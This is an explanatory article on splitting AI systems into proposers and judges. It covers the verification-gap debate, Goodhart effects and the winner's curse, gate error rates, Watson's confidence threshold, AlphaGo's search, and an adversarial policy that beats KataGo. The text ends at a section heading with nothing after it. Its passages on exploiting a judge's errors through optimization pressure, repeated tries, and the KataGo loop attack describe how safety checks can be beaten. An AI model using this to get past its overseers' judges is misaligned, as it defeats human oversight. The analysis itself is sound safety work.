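# Separating proposal from judgment as a safety design pattern

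## What separating proposal from judgment means

Separating proposal from judgment means building an AI system from two parts. The proposer produces candidates, such as answers to a question, moves in a game, plans, or actions on a computer. The judge scores, ranks, approves or blocks them. People often divide work this way too. At a magazine that prints one cartoon a week, for example, ten cartoonists might act as the proposer by sending in sketches, and an editor, who may not be able to draw, acts as the judge by picking the one to print.

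The idea is about as old as AI. Programs in the 1950s used "generate and test", in which one procedure produces possible solutions and another checks each of them. In his 1960 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky pointed out that any solvable problem is trivial in principle if a machine can check answers, because it can try every possible one. He added that this is hopeless in practice, since chess alone involves some 10^120 move choices.

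### Three uses of a verdict

Judgment can be used to rank proposals, gate them, or train the proposer. A magazine editor who picks the best of ten cartoon sketches is ranking. A lawyer who can stop the chosen cartoon from going to print is gating, because the lawyer approves or rejects that cartoon without comparing it with others. If the cartoonists notice which sketches the editor picks and start drawing more like them, the editor's choices are training them. In an AI system, training means adjusting the proposer's parameters so that it produces high-scoring candidates more often.

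These uses differ in optimization pressure, which is how strongly the system selects or trains candidates for a high score from the judge. A gate that checks each candidate once usually applies little pressure, since most ordinary candidates pass. The pressure grows if the bar is very high or if the proposer may try again after a refusal. Ranking applies more, depending on the number of candidates. Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. That candidate scores in roughly the top 1/n of what the proposer would have produced anyway, or the top 1% when n is 100.

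Training has no such limit. Each round shifts the proposer toward whatever scored well in the round before, and after thousands of rounds it may routinely produce candidates that it would originally have produced once in a billion tries. So a mistake that the judge makes only on very odd candidates hardly matters for a gate and matters a little for best-of-10, but it can shape most of what a training run produces.

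### Why designers split the work

One benefit of separating proposal from judgment is that engineers can test and change the judge on its own. They can test it by giving it candidates whose quality they already know and counting its mistakes. They can also make it stricter, or replace it with a better one, without changing the proposer. In a system that goes straight from question to answer, the same component holds both the skill to produce answers and the standards for judging them, so it is hard to adjust one without affecting the other.

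Separating proposal from judgment improves safety only if the judge's mistakes are mostly unrelated to the proposer's, a property called independence. If both learned from the same data, they may share blind spots, and the judge's review then adds very little.

The rest of the appeal is the verification gap, the amount by which checking a candidate is easier than producing a good one. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds more everyday examples: a sudoku takes a while to solve but almost no time to check, and a website that took a team of engineers years to write takes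 a visitor a few minutes to try out. Where the gap is wide, a fairly weak judge can supervise a much stronger proposer, but people disagree about how wide it usually is.

### Is checking really easier than producing?

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argued in December 2022 that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. OpenAI hoped to have AI systems produce alignment research while people evaluated it, which saves effort only if evaluation is easier. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* draws evidence from very different areas. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that a large class of problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they couldn't play in. Shoppers can compare two phones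 without being able to build either, and employers judge work in far less time than it takes to do it.

The most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a big machine learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper there takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. When the conference had separate committees review the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the accept-or-reject decisions. Review therefore provides real signal for about a hundredth of the effort of writing, but the signal is weaker than 77% suggests, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, since two committees can fall for the same polished but empty paper.

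Leike also listed exceptions, where evaluating something is harder than producing it. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Nutritional supplements are often bad because buyers can't check them without a laboratory. Leike also warned that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, and that reviewing code without being allowed to run it might be harder than rewriting it.

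That same month, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputed the general principle that verification is easier than generation in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Wentworth argued that the intuition comes from thinking about problems in NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. It therefore supports only the much weaker claim that verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually halts. Writing one is easy, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

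The obvious reply, raised in the comments, is that a judge can reject a program if it isn't clear whether it halts, and ask for one where it is clear. Another commenter's example shows how much this helps. It is easy to make a number that is the product of exactly two primes, but very hard to confirm that a given large number is one, because that requires factoring it. However, whoever made the number knows the two primes, and the check is easy if they supply them. The example therefore supports either side of the argument, depending on whether the proposer has to supply evidence along with the candidate.

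That technique stops working when the judge has to confirm that something is absent. A proposer can point to a bug for the judge to confirm, but it is much harder to supply evidence that a long program has no hidden flaws. The reviewer has to search the whole program to rule out a flaw that someone needed only one good place to hide. Wentworth's side of the comment thread relied on this point, arguing that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The other side answered that delegation requires only a decent chance of catching each problem.

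Wentworth later returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He uses ordinary household goods as the test. If checking is fundamentally easy, then delegating work is basically viable. If it isn't, a house full of things bought from strangers should be full of flaws that the buyer never noticed. Defenders of the principle can accept that these flaws exist, because they are comparing buying a refrigerator with making one oneself, and buying is still the better option.

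Both positions seem right about the cases they start from. Leike's examples mostly involve candidates made by people who were trying to do the task well, and there checking is usually cheaper. Wentworth's objection bites when the judge has to handle anything that might turn up, and it bites hardest when something has selected the candidates for getting past the judge. Optimization pressure does exactly that, even if nobody involved has bad intentions. (How much cheaper checking is for a particular kind of work is something to measure, and the answer varies.)

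### Goodhart's law and the winner's curse

Designers care about a candidate's true value, or how good it is by their own standard. The system has a proxy score, assigned by the judge, which stands in for the true value and can differ from it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The better-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

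The collapse can happen in several ways. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- In the regressional variant, the score is true value plus some noise, and selecting for the score also selects for the noise. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is drafting basketball players on height alone.
- In the extremal variant, the score tracks true value among ordinary candidates and stops doing so among extreme ones, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
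- In the causal variant, the system pushes on something that merely accompanies quality. Informative answers tend to be long, so a judge may come to reward length, and longer answers then win without being any better.
- In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals works out what the measure rewards and exploits it.

Noise is the mildest of these, and nobody can eliminate it. It produces the winner's curse, which Heller (2026) recounts in *Bayesian Estimation in Common-Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* was first identified in auctions of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Each company estimates how much oil a tract holds, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, so the winner overpays.

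The same thing happens without an auction or rivals. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even when no single estimate is biased. In their example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85, even though the option's true value is zero.

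A proposer's candidates usually differ in quality. Suppose their true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge's score for each candidate is its true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. A candidate picked at random is worth 0 on average. The variances of the value and the error add up to 2, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41.

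*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the expected distance between the largest and smallest draws from a standard normal distribution as 3.078 for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100. The distribution is symmetric, so the largest draw should be half that distance above the mean, at 1.539 or 2.508. Multiplying by √2 gives an expected winning score of about 2.18 for the best of 10 and 3.55 for the best of 100.

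On average, half of that total is true value, because value and error have identical distributions and count equally in the sum. The top-scoring candidate of 10 therefore has an expected true value of about 1.09, and the top-scoring candidate of 100 about 1.77. The table adds two more sample sizes from the same source and, for comparison, a judge that makes no errors.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value with an error-free judge |
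|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

The winner's true value rises with the number of candidates, and the noisy judge with 100 candidates does better than the perfect judge with 10. But half of the winning score is error in every row, so the overstatement also grows, from 1.09 with 10 candidates to 1.77 with 100.

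Anyone who knows the two variances can correct for this by halving every score, a simple form of the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend. The correction removes the average overstatement, which matters for a gate with a fixed standard, but the same candidate still wins. To get a better winner, designers need a judge with less error. The share of the winning score that reflects true value equals the variance of true value divided by the variance of the score, so cutting the error's variance to a quarter would raise that share from 50% to 80%.

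High scores are less reliable when errors are heavy-tailed. In a normal distribution, huge errors are so rare that a very high score nearly always reflects some real quality as well as luck. Heavy-tailed distributions, such as power laws, occasionally produce huge errors, so the most likely explanation for an enormous score is one enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the passing score without limit brings the expected true value back down to the average of unselected candidates. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) found that with power-law errors of this sort, score and true value become negatively correlated among the top scorers. If the tail of the error is heaviest for the very worst candidates,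 the expected outcome can get worse without limit.

Suppose a judge scores every candidate correctly, except that one in 1,000 triggers a glitch and gets a score of 100 regardless of its true value. The top-scoring of 10 candidates then has an expected true value of about 1.52, and the top-scoring of 100 about 2.27. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the glitch, and the expected true value falls to about 1.2. With 5,000, it is close to zero. Pushing the score up so far that true value falls is called overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it in judges that learn their standards from data.

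To see which kind of error real judges make, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two openly available judges of chatbot answers gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but the favorable results also assume that a judge's errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably false for such judges.

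### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

A gate either passes or blocks each candidate, so the natural way to measure it is to count its mistakes. By convention, an alarm is called a "positive". The false negative rate is the share of bad candidates that the judge lets through, and recall is one minus this rate. The false positive rate is the share of good candidates that the judge blocks. As a commenter on Wentworth's post noted about medical tests, it is trivial to get the false negative rate to zero by blocking everything, or the false positive rate to zero by blocking nothing. Keeping both low at once is difficult, because making a given judge stricter lets fewer bad candidates through but blocks more good ones.

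When bad candidates are rare, most of a judge's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 candidates are bad, and the judge has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 18 of the bad ones and misses 2. It also blocks 49 of the 980 good ones, so almost three quarters of its alarms are false, and whoever handles them may well start approving blocked candidates without checking them.

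Repeated tries also raise the effective false negative rate. If a judge misses 10% of bad candidates and the proposer can submit ten different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent. A proposer that adjusts each new attempt based on the last refusal would probably need fewer tries to get a bad candidate through.

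## IBM Watson: scoring hundreds of candidate answers

IBM built Watson, a question-answering system, to play the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's best players ever, in a two-game match. Watson's judge ranks several hundred candidate answers and estimates how likely the best one is to be right. It also acts as a gate, because that estimate usually determines whether Watson answers at all.

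On *Jeopardy!*, the first player to press a buzzer after the host reads a clue gets to answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so staying silent is often the right choice. An older IBM system, PIQUANT, would have lost badly under these rules. On a sample of 500 clues it got 13% right, and even on the 5% where it was most confident it got only 47% right.

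### From a clue to a list of candidates

Watson runs on software called DeepQA, which Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) describe step by step in *Building Watson*. DeepQA starts by parsing the clue and looking for the word that gives the type of answer. For example, the type is "maneuver" in a clue that asks for a maneuver from the 1500s that speeds up a game and involves two pieces of the same color (castling, in chess). In 20,000 clues the team found 2,500 different types, far too many to build a database for each. DeepQA also breaks up complicated clues. If a clue asks for the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States has no diplomatic relations, DeepQA can first look for the four countries and then compare their locations.

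The proposer then runs several search engines over a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books, since Watson had no internet access during play. Other programs turn the results into candidates, for example by taking the title of an article or the names in a passage. The team tuned this stage to miss as few right answers as possible, even if that meant including many wrong ones. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. For the other 15% or so, the right answer usually never reached the judge, so better scoring could not recover it.

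### Fifty scorers and an evidence profile

A quick first check, the soft filter, cuts the list to roughly 100 candidates using tests that need little computation, such as how likely a candidate is to be of the right type. Candidates that don't pass skip the detailed scoring and go straight to the final ranking. Watson uses the filter because detailed scoring is slow. Early versions took two hours per clue on a single processor, and IBM had to spread the work over 2,500 processor cores to get an answer in three to five seconds. Most of the deep analysis goes into checking candidates rather than finding them, so Watson's design doesn't depend on checking needing little computation.

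For each remaining candidate, DeepQA searches again, this time requiring the candidate to appear in the results. One clue reads "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and a search that includes "Nixon" finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scorers then rate the evidence. One counts the words that the clue and the passage share, and another looks for matching sequences of words. Both give Ford nearly the same score as Nixon. A third compares the logical structure of the clue and the passage and gives Nixon the higher score, because Nixon received the pardon. Other scorers check facts such as dates. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a date scorer ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

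The team grouped the scores into an evidence profile, a chart of how strongly each kind of evidence supports a candidate, so that people could see why one candidate beat another. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country." Bolivia scores well on popularity, and a simple search favors it, because newspapers have often covered its border dispute with Chile. Argentina, the right answer, has much stronger support from geographical data, the retrieved passages and the reliability of their sources. Watson ranks Argentina first, and the profile shows an engineer that geography and text outweighed popularity. If Bolivia had won, the profile would have shown which kind of evidence to investigate.

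The map data also made the judge partly independent of the text search. Text search tends to return whatever people write about most, and a judge that relied on popularity would have made the same mistake.

Finally, DeepQA merges candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines their scores. A statistical model then ranks the candidates and estimates the probability that each is right. The team trained this model on old clues with known answers, so it learned how much weight each scorer deserved, with separate versions for different kinds of question. (A scorer that helps with factual clues may be useless on puns.)

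Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, measured how much this scoring added. On 3,508 clues that the developers had never looked at, the full system ranked the right answer first 71.1% of the time. Without any of the 50 evidence scorers, the system ranked answers using information from the search stage, and the figure fell to 50.0%. Removing any single scorer lowered the figure by less than one percentage point, because the scorers overlap so much that when one fails, others usually make up for it. But this overlap also makes a faulty scorer hard to spot in the overall results, so the team had to test scorers in other ways, such as adding them one at a time to a much simpler system.

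### Swapping parts for a different test

If DeepQA's parts are really separate, engineers should be able to replace some without rebuilding the rest. IBM and Carnegie Mellon University tried this in 2008 with questions from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, whose question-answering contest used much simpler wording than *Jeopardy!*. Unmodified, DeepQA got about 35% of them right. The team then added components from PIQUANT and from OpenEphyra, an open-source system, to identify answer types and generate candidates. They also retrained the ranking model on TREC questions, which reset the weight of each scorer. The new parts took only a few weeks to add, and accuracy rose above 60%. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra had each scored below 50% on TREC questions, even though both were built for that contest.

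When the team repeated the experiment in 2010, accuracy was 51% before adaptation, up from 35% in 2008, and 67% after. Much of the work done for *Jeopardy!* therefore seems to have carried over to TREC without tuning. This is good evidence that the parts could be swapped, but weaker evidence for the value of a separate judge, because the team changed the proposer and the judge at the same time and Ferrucci and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed.

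### The confidence threshold

Watson buzzes if its confidence in the top answer is above a threshold. As with any gate, a higher threshold blocks some right answers along with the wrong ones, and how many depends on the quality of the confidence estimates. Suppose a system's top answer is right on 40% of clues. With perfect confidence estimates, it could answer only the half of the clues where it was most confident and get 80% of those right, while with worthless estimates it would get 40% right no matter how few clues it answered.

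By the end of 2008, Watson got about 70% of its answers right when it attempted the 70% of clues where its confidence was highest. By 2010, it got about 85% right when it attempted the same share of clues. Winners of past *Jeopardy!* games typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right, though they could answer only when they were first to the buzzer.

Combining the 85% figure with Brown and colleagues' 71% overall accuracy gives a rough idea of the gate's mistakes. For 1,000 clues it would look like this:

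| | Watson answers | Watson stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer is right | 595 | 115 | 710 |
| Top answer is wrong | 105 | 185 | 290 |

The false negative rate is about 36% (105 of 290), and the false positive rate is about 16% (115 of 710). These rates are approximate because the two figures come from different versions of Watson. A gate that let through a third of all dangerous actions would be nearly useless as a safety measure. The same error rate is good enough to beat champions at *Jeopardy!* because a wrong answer loses only as much money as a right one wins.

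Those stakes also explain where IBM set the threshold. With confidence *c* on a clue worth *D* dollars, the expected change in score from answering is *cD* − (1 − *c*)*D*, which is positive whenever *c* is above 50%. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, report that Watson's default threshold was near 50% for this reason. They also found that a player should buzz at slightly lower confidence, because staying silent gives opponents a chance to score. Let *G* be how much a right answer raises a player's chance of winning the game, and *N* the (negative) change if the player stays silent. Buzzing is then worthwhile when *c* is at least *G*/(2*G* − *N*). For a $1,000 clue early in a game between average human players, their simulations gave *G* = 3.25 percentage points and *N* = −0.86, which puts the threshold at about 44%. They thought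 50% might still have been the prudent choice for Watson, because its confidence estimates were slightly too high in that range and its wrong answers often helped opponents find the right one.

Near the end of a game, a separate program recalculated the threshold from the scores. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 on the last clue before the final round, and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800. The clue was worth $800. A right answer would guarantee victory, and a wrong one would leave Watson no worse off than staying silent, since in either case the second-placed player would need to get the clue right to keep a chance of winning. The best threshold was therefore zero. In other positions the program prevented Watson from buzzing, however high its confidence. These adjustments required no change to the part of Watson that found answers, so the separation made Watson easier to control.

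### "What is Toronto?????"

The threshold couldn't help in the final round of a game, where every player has to answer. At the end of the first televised game, the category was U.S. Cities, and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", with the question marks showing its low confidence.

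Mind Matters (2019) quotes Stephen Baker, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, as putting Watson's confidence at 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. At that confidence, Watson would not have answered an ordinary clue. Rashid (2011), in *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, gives a confidence of about 30%, which may be a mix-up with an earlier clue. That clue was a Daily Double, which the player who picks it must answer, and Watson guessed correctly with 32% confidence. A forced answer can therefore be right, but the gate no longer protects against wrong ones.

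Watson still lost only $947 of its $36,681, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*. Players bet after seeing the category but before seeing the clue, so Rashid's article must be wrong to attribute the small bet to Watson's low confidence in its answer. Tesauro and colleagues explain that a separate model estimated Watson's chances from the category title alone, and they list U.S. Cities among the categories where that estimate was unusually low. Watson limited its loss by betting little while it could still choose how much to risk.

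In an interview with Roell in *The best books on Watson*, Baker recalls that the team had considered letting Watson say it didn't know. That would have spared IBM some embarrassment, but Watson would have lost the same $947.

Watson considered a Canadian city because its ranking model had learned to give little weight to *Jeopardy!* categories, which are often jokes or loose hints. The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* gives a second-hand account, from someone who had worked with the team, that an early version used the category as a strict filter, which would have excluded Toronto. The team reportedly switched the filter off because Watson got more answers right without it. Strict rules can exclude correct answers. In Baker's example, a system that looked up names in a list of women's names would never suggest Alice Cooper as a male rock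 star. IBM chose the judge that was right more often on average, even though it occasionally gave an answer that no person would give.

### Why nothing exploited the judge

Watson's scorers had many weaknesses, but the proposer had no way to learn to exploit them. Its search engines could only return text already in the collection, which people had written for other reasons, and nobody trained the engines to find candidates that would score well. The scorer that counted shared words, for example, would be very easy to fool. A proposer that could write its own evidence and was rewarded for high scores might soon learn to repeat the clue with a name added.

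The number of candidates was also small. Picking the best of about 100 still brings some winner's curse, but the team trained the confidence model on lists that DeepQA had produced in the same way, so the model could learn how often a high-scoring answer is wrong. The slight overconfidence that Tesauro and colleagues found may be the part of the winner's curse that this training didn't remove.

The strongest optimization pressure probably came from the engineers, who ran more than 7,000 experiments in about four years and kept the changes that improved the results. But they measured those results against known right answers rather than the judge's own scores, and no developer ever looked at the training or test clues. As another check, Watson played 55 practice games in the autumn of 2010 against former contestants who had reached at least the semifinals of the show's Tournament of Champions,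 and won 39 of them.

Some very strong human players found a weakness in Watson. Its accuracy rose by about 4% over a category as it learned from the answers already revealed, so these players started with the highest-value clues, before Watson could learn from the easier ones. Tesauro and colleagues saw this in informal tests just before the televised match and suspected that Jennings and Rutter picked some of their clues for the same reason.

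## Go programs: search guided by a learned evaluation

Watson's judge scored a list of candidates that other programs had already produced. In a Go program, the judge's scores also determine which candidates the program examines next, so a single move can depend on thousands of scores. An opponent in Go can also steer the game toward positions that the judge scores incorrectly, which Watson's opponents could hardly do.

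In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A game lasts about 150 turns, with about 250 legal moves at each turn, so no computer can examine every line of play. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and became the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how it works.

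### The proposer and the judge

AlphaGo's proposer is the policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

The judge has two parts, a value network and a rollout. The value network takes a position and estimates who would win if both sides played well. The team trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that a program had played against itself. When they used many positions from the same game, the network memorized the results instead of learning to judge new positions. In a rollout, a fast but crude policy plays the game out to the end and the program checks who won, which gives the exact result of a badly played game.

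The AlphaGo team also had a second policy network, improved through self-play, that beat the human-imitating network in more than 80% of games. Yet AlphaGo was stronger when the human-imitating network proposed moves, presumably because human players consider a wider range of promising moves, while the improved network concentrated on a single move. When a separate judge chooses, it matters more that the proposer includes the good move than that it ranks that move first.

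### One step of the search

Monte Carlo tree search combines the two parts. AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations, starting from the current position. Each simulation walks down the tree, and at each position it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

- *Q*(*a*) is the judge's average score for the positions that earlier simulations reached through *a*, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).
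- *P*(*a*) is the probability that the policy network gives to *a*.
- *n*(*a*) is the number of earlier simulations that took *a*, also called its visits, and *N* is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position.
- *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. AlphaGo used 5.

The first term favors moves that have scored well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the proposer likes and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three reasonable moves:

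| Move | *P* | Visits | *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.3 | 15 | −0.20 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −0.30 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The next simulation takes B, even though A has scored much better, because B has had few visits. Suppose it reaches a new position that the value network scores at −0.2, and the rollout from there ends in a loss, which counts as −1. AlphaGo weights the two equally, so the position scores −0.6. B's average over 16 visits falls to −0.225 and its total to 0.66. A's total is still 0.67, so the simulation after that takes A. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it also looks for the opponent's strongest replies.

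When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value. Silver and colleagues chose this rule because it is less sensitive to outliers, and it protects against the winner's curse. A move with three visits can have a high average by luck, but a move usually collects thousands of visits only if its average stays high as the judge scores more positions. If the most-visited move doesn't also have the highest average, AlphaGo searches for longer.

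### What each part added

The team measured each part's contribution by removing parts and playing the resulting versions against each other. They rated the versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
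| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |

The version without the policy network used a simpler program to propose moves. Adding judgment and search to the proposer raised its rating by almost 1,400 points. Judging positions with both rollouts and the value network also helped. The full version beat the one without rollouts in 99% of games and the one without the value network in 95%, as expected if the two methods make largely unrelated mistakes.

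More search also made AlphaGo stronger. Its rating rose from 2,203 with one search thread to 2,890 with 40. A longer search gives the program more chances to find a position that the judge overrates, but it also helps correct such errors. A move with a high score gets more visits, which explore the opponent's replies, and if one of those replies refutes the move, its average score falls. Near the end of a game, the search can also reach finished positions, where the rules determine the winner and the judge's estimate no longer matters. A system that picks the best of many language-model answers usually doesn't test its top choice further in this way.

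### AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Its single neural network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses no rollouts.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played millions of games against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

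(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme parameters. Here *z* is the actual result of the game (1 or −1) and *v* is the network's prediction of it. For each move *a*, *p*(*a*) is the network's probability and *π*(*a*) is the probability that the search assigned, based on visits. The judge therefore learns from real results. The proposer learns to suggest right away the moves that the search found only after a lot of work, which gives the next search a better starting point.

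After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A larger version that trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Search still added about 2,100 points, even after the proposer had learned from so much of it.

Merging the two networks raised the program's rating by about 600 points, but it probably made the judge less independent of the proposer. If the shared part of the network misses a danger, the network may both fail to propose the defending move and overestimate the program's chances of winning. Self-play has a similar weakness, because actual game results correct the judge only in the kinds of positions that come up when the program plays itself.

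### An opponent that amateurs can beat

Both a Go program's own search and an outside opponent can test its judge. The search looks for moves the judge scores highly, and exploring the replies tends to expose the judge's mistakes. The opponent can look for positions that the judge scores highly but the program is actually losing.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) built such an opponent for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo works much like AlphaGo Zero. The attackers couldn't see its parameters, but they could run its network on any position. They trained a second Go program, the adversary, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and during its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An otherwise weak player can beat KataGo only when KataGo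 blunders, so this training selected for positions that cause blunders.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The team responded with a hand-written rule, outside the network, that stops KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and the patched KataGo was nearly as strong as the original. But the rule also created a new weakness, because it forced KataGo to play in some positions where passing is the right move and any other move loses stones.

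The team then trained a new adversary against the patched version, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The adversary found a different attack that also worked against the unpatched version. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is far stronger than any human, yet it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

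The adversary plays badly. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level over more than 2,300 games on a public server. It wins by luring KataGo into building a group of stones that loops around and connects to itself. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

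The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes one of these games. The adversary started encircling KataGo's group at move 74, and KataGo could have saved it at any time until move 189. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who analyzed the game, thought that a player with only a few months' experience might have found a saving move.

Pelrine also learned the attack from the game records. Wang and colleagues report that, without a computer's help, he used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. The adversary had therefore found a general misunderstanding of loops that a person could learn to exploit, rather than memorizing a sequence of moves.

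### How far search corrected the mistake

KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it still lost most games. It lost 97% of games with 4,096 visits, 82% with 1 million and 72% with 10 million. Those figures alone don't show that search improves KataGo's judgment of loops, because KataGo might just build fewer loops when it searches more. To check, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move to an earlier version of the adversary. In each game they found the last position where KataGo could still have won and gave KataGo more time there.

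| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

So search did correct most of these mistakes. But the final adversary had trained against versions of KataGo that searched more, and its traps took more moves to play out. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. If three moves look plausible at each turn, two extra moves multiply the number of continuations by nine.

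The hardest test used five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when Wang and colleagues gave it a billion visits per position, roughly 100 times as many as programs use in typical computer tournaments.

The likely explanation is that search averages the judge's scores, and averaging removes only mistakes that differ from one position to the next. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 positions with a typical error of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the average will typically be off by only 0.003. If the judge wrongly treats the same loop as safe in all 10,000, the average is as wrong as the individual scores. The search then gets the right answer only by reaching positions where the opponent has captured the loop or is about to. The proposer makes this less likely, because it is unlikely to suggest moves that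 defend a group the network treats as safe.

KataGo's estimates in another game on the team's website are consistent with this. Its estimated chance of winning was 91% at move 248, less than 1% at its next turn, and above 99% by move 254. The estimate swung three more times before the adversary captured the loop at move 273. With the capture so close, the search may have found the threat on some turns and missed it on others.

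### Three attempts at a defense

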